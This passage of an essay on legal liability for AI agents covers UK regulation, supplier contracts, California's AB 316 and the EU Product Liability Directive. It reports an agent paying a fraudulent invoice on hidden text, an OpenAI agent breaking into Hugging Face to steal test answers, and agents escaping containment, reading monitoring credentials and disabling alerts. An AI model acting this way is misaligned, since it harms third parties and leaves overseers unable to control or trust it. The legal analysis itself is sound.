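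The review says that regulators and customers need to know what an agent did, on what authority and with what result. It also recommends that the FCA develop AI agents to supervise firms, partly because many firms use the same models, and a fault in one model could harm customers across the industry before any single firm noticed a pattern. In the case of the fraudulent invoice, a good record would show whether the fund had authorised a payment of that size, but not why the agent relied on the hidden text.

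Somebody also has to decide how well an agent should perform. Judges usually assess a person's conduct by imagining themselves in the same position, which they can't do with a machine. For now, Reed and colleagues suggest asking whether the agent did at least as well as a person would have done. That standard is easy to apply to the Hugging Face case, because an employee who stole test answers from another company would plainly have fallen short. It is less helpful when agents make different mistakes from people, since an agent that makes far fewer errors overall may still make some that no person would.

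### Contracts that leave the customer with the risk

The fund could try to protect itself by contract, as ESMA expects of a firm that buys a trading algorithm. It could ask its supplier for test results, promises about performance, and compensation if the agent misbehaves. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist such terms for agents, because the main risk is so hard to predict.

Suppose the supplier charges £20,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees. If the agent pays £500,000 to a criminal, the fund can recover at most £20,000 from the supplier and loses the other £480,000. The supplier knows most about the weakness but has little financial reason to fix it, apart from its reputation. English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but they are less willing to help a large company that could have negotiated.

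A regulator can strengthen the customer's position. The FCA requires firms that outsource important work to make sure the supplier discloses developments that might affect its performance, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to data and premises. Suppliers of computing services responded by offering special terms for financial firms, and suppliers of agents could do the same. These duties secure information and access, but they don't entitle the firm to compensation.

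A limit of this kind binds only the companies that agreed to it. If the agent enters a stranger's computer, the stranger can still sue either company for the full loss, provided the law gives her a claim.

### New rules in California and Europe

California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, has been in force since 1 January 2026. The tribunal in *Moffatt* rejected much the same argument. The statute still lets defendants argue about foreseeability, causation and the fault of other people.

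AB 316 therefore rules out a bad defence but does not create a new claim. In the invoice example, neither the developer nor the fund could blame the agent alone. Each could still argue that the fraud was unforeseeable or that the other was at fault, and the claimant would still have to prove that somebody was careless. OpenAI has said the Hugging Face intrusion involved dangerous actions "that no human directed". AB 316 is written for claims by plaintiffs harmed by an AI system, so it may not apply directly to the state's suit. Either way, the main dispute will be over what OpenAI should have foreseen.

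The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further, but for a smaller group of victims. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law. Unlike the law it replaces, it clearly treats software as a product, including software used over the internet. Liability remains strict, but victims must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage.

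Several of its provisions apply well to AI agents. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. A maker remains liable for defects that arise later from software under its control, such as an update. If the maker refuses to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A contract cannot take these rights away from the victim.

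The Directive covers only some kinds of harm, however. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use for professional purposes. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but not if it books the wrong flight, because that loss is purely financial. Moffatt would also have had no claim for his fare, and Hugging Face would have none because companies cannot claim at all. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in other AI cases, but abandoned it in 2025.

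Makers can also escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. Published reports of incidents make the defence harder to use, just as they make harm more foreseeable in negligence claims.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU's AI Act fits agents badly. Lawmakers designed it for systems with a fairly settled purpose and a stable level of risk, whereas the same agent might order stationery and then sort job applications. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but a general-purpose agent is not necessarily high-risk, so the main duties may not apply to it. A company that uses an agent for a high-risk purpose that its developer did not intend can take on the developer's duties, including some it may lack the knowledge to carry out.

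### Whether strict rules would deter useful agents

None of these measures makes a company liable for everything its agent does. Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for whoever deploys an agent as an open question, and warn that it would discourage the use of agents unless companies could practically manage and insure the risk. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry about barring Perplexity from Amazon, which it thought would reduce consumers' choice and needlessly hold back a new technology.

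Bathaee feared that strict liability would keep new companies out of the market, and the same could happen with agents. An agent that compares prices across a hundred shops could save many users money. If the risk of liability kept companies from building it, those users would miss the savings and have no legal claim for them.

One reply is that a company can limit an agent's mistakes without predicting them, much as pre-trade controls limit those of a trading system. If the fund gives its agent an account containing only £300, the agent cannot pay a criminal £500,000, whatever instructions the hidden text contains. Reed and colleagues argue similarly from data protection law that a firm needs technical limits on what an agent can do as well as a policy of reviewing its decisions later. On this view, strict rules would mainly deter people from giving agents more access than the task needs.

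European data protection law offers some evidence about the deterrent effect of strict rules. Reed and colleagues describe its duties as formally absolute, and regulators have refused to treat an AI system's autonomy as an excuse. In March 2023 Italy's regulator temporarily banned ChatGPT because it was including personal data in its answers without a legal basis. OpenAI made changes and the service returned about a month later, so the rules did not drive away a useful product. This example somewhat understates the deterrent effect of strict rules, because regulators usually soften these duties in practice by being lenient with firms that follow their guidance.

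The events of 2026 also weaken the comparison with pre-trade controls. Knight Capital's program could not have tampered with a limit on its orders. OpenAI's agents got out of an environment built to contain them and read credentials belonging to the company's monitoring tool. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A limit on an agent works only if the agent cannot reach it, so a bank's refusal to pay more than an account's balance is much more reliable than a barrier inside the computer where the agent runs.

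Reliable containment may therefore cost far more than a cap on orders, and some projects will not be worth it. If developers do not pay for containment, companies like Hugging Face bear the risk instead, although they have no say in the test and receive none of the profit. When OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, it said it was putting strict controls on its research systems while it repaired the weaknesses, and accepted that this would slow its research.
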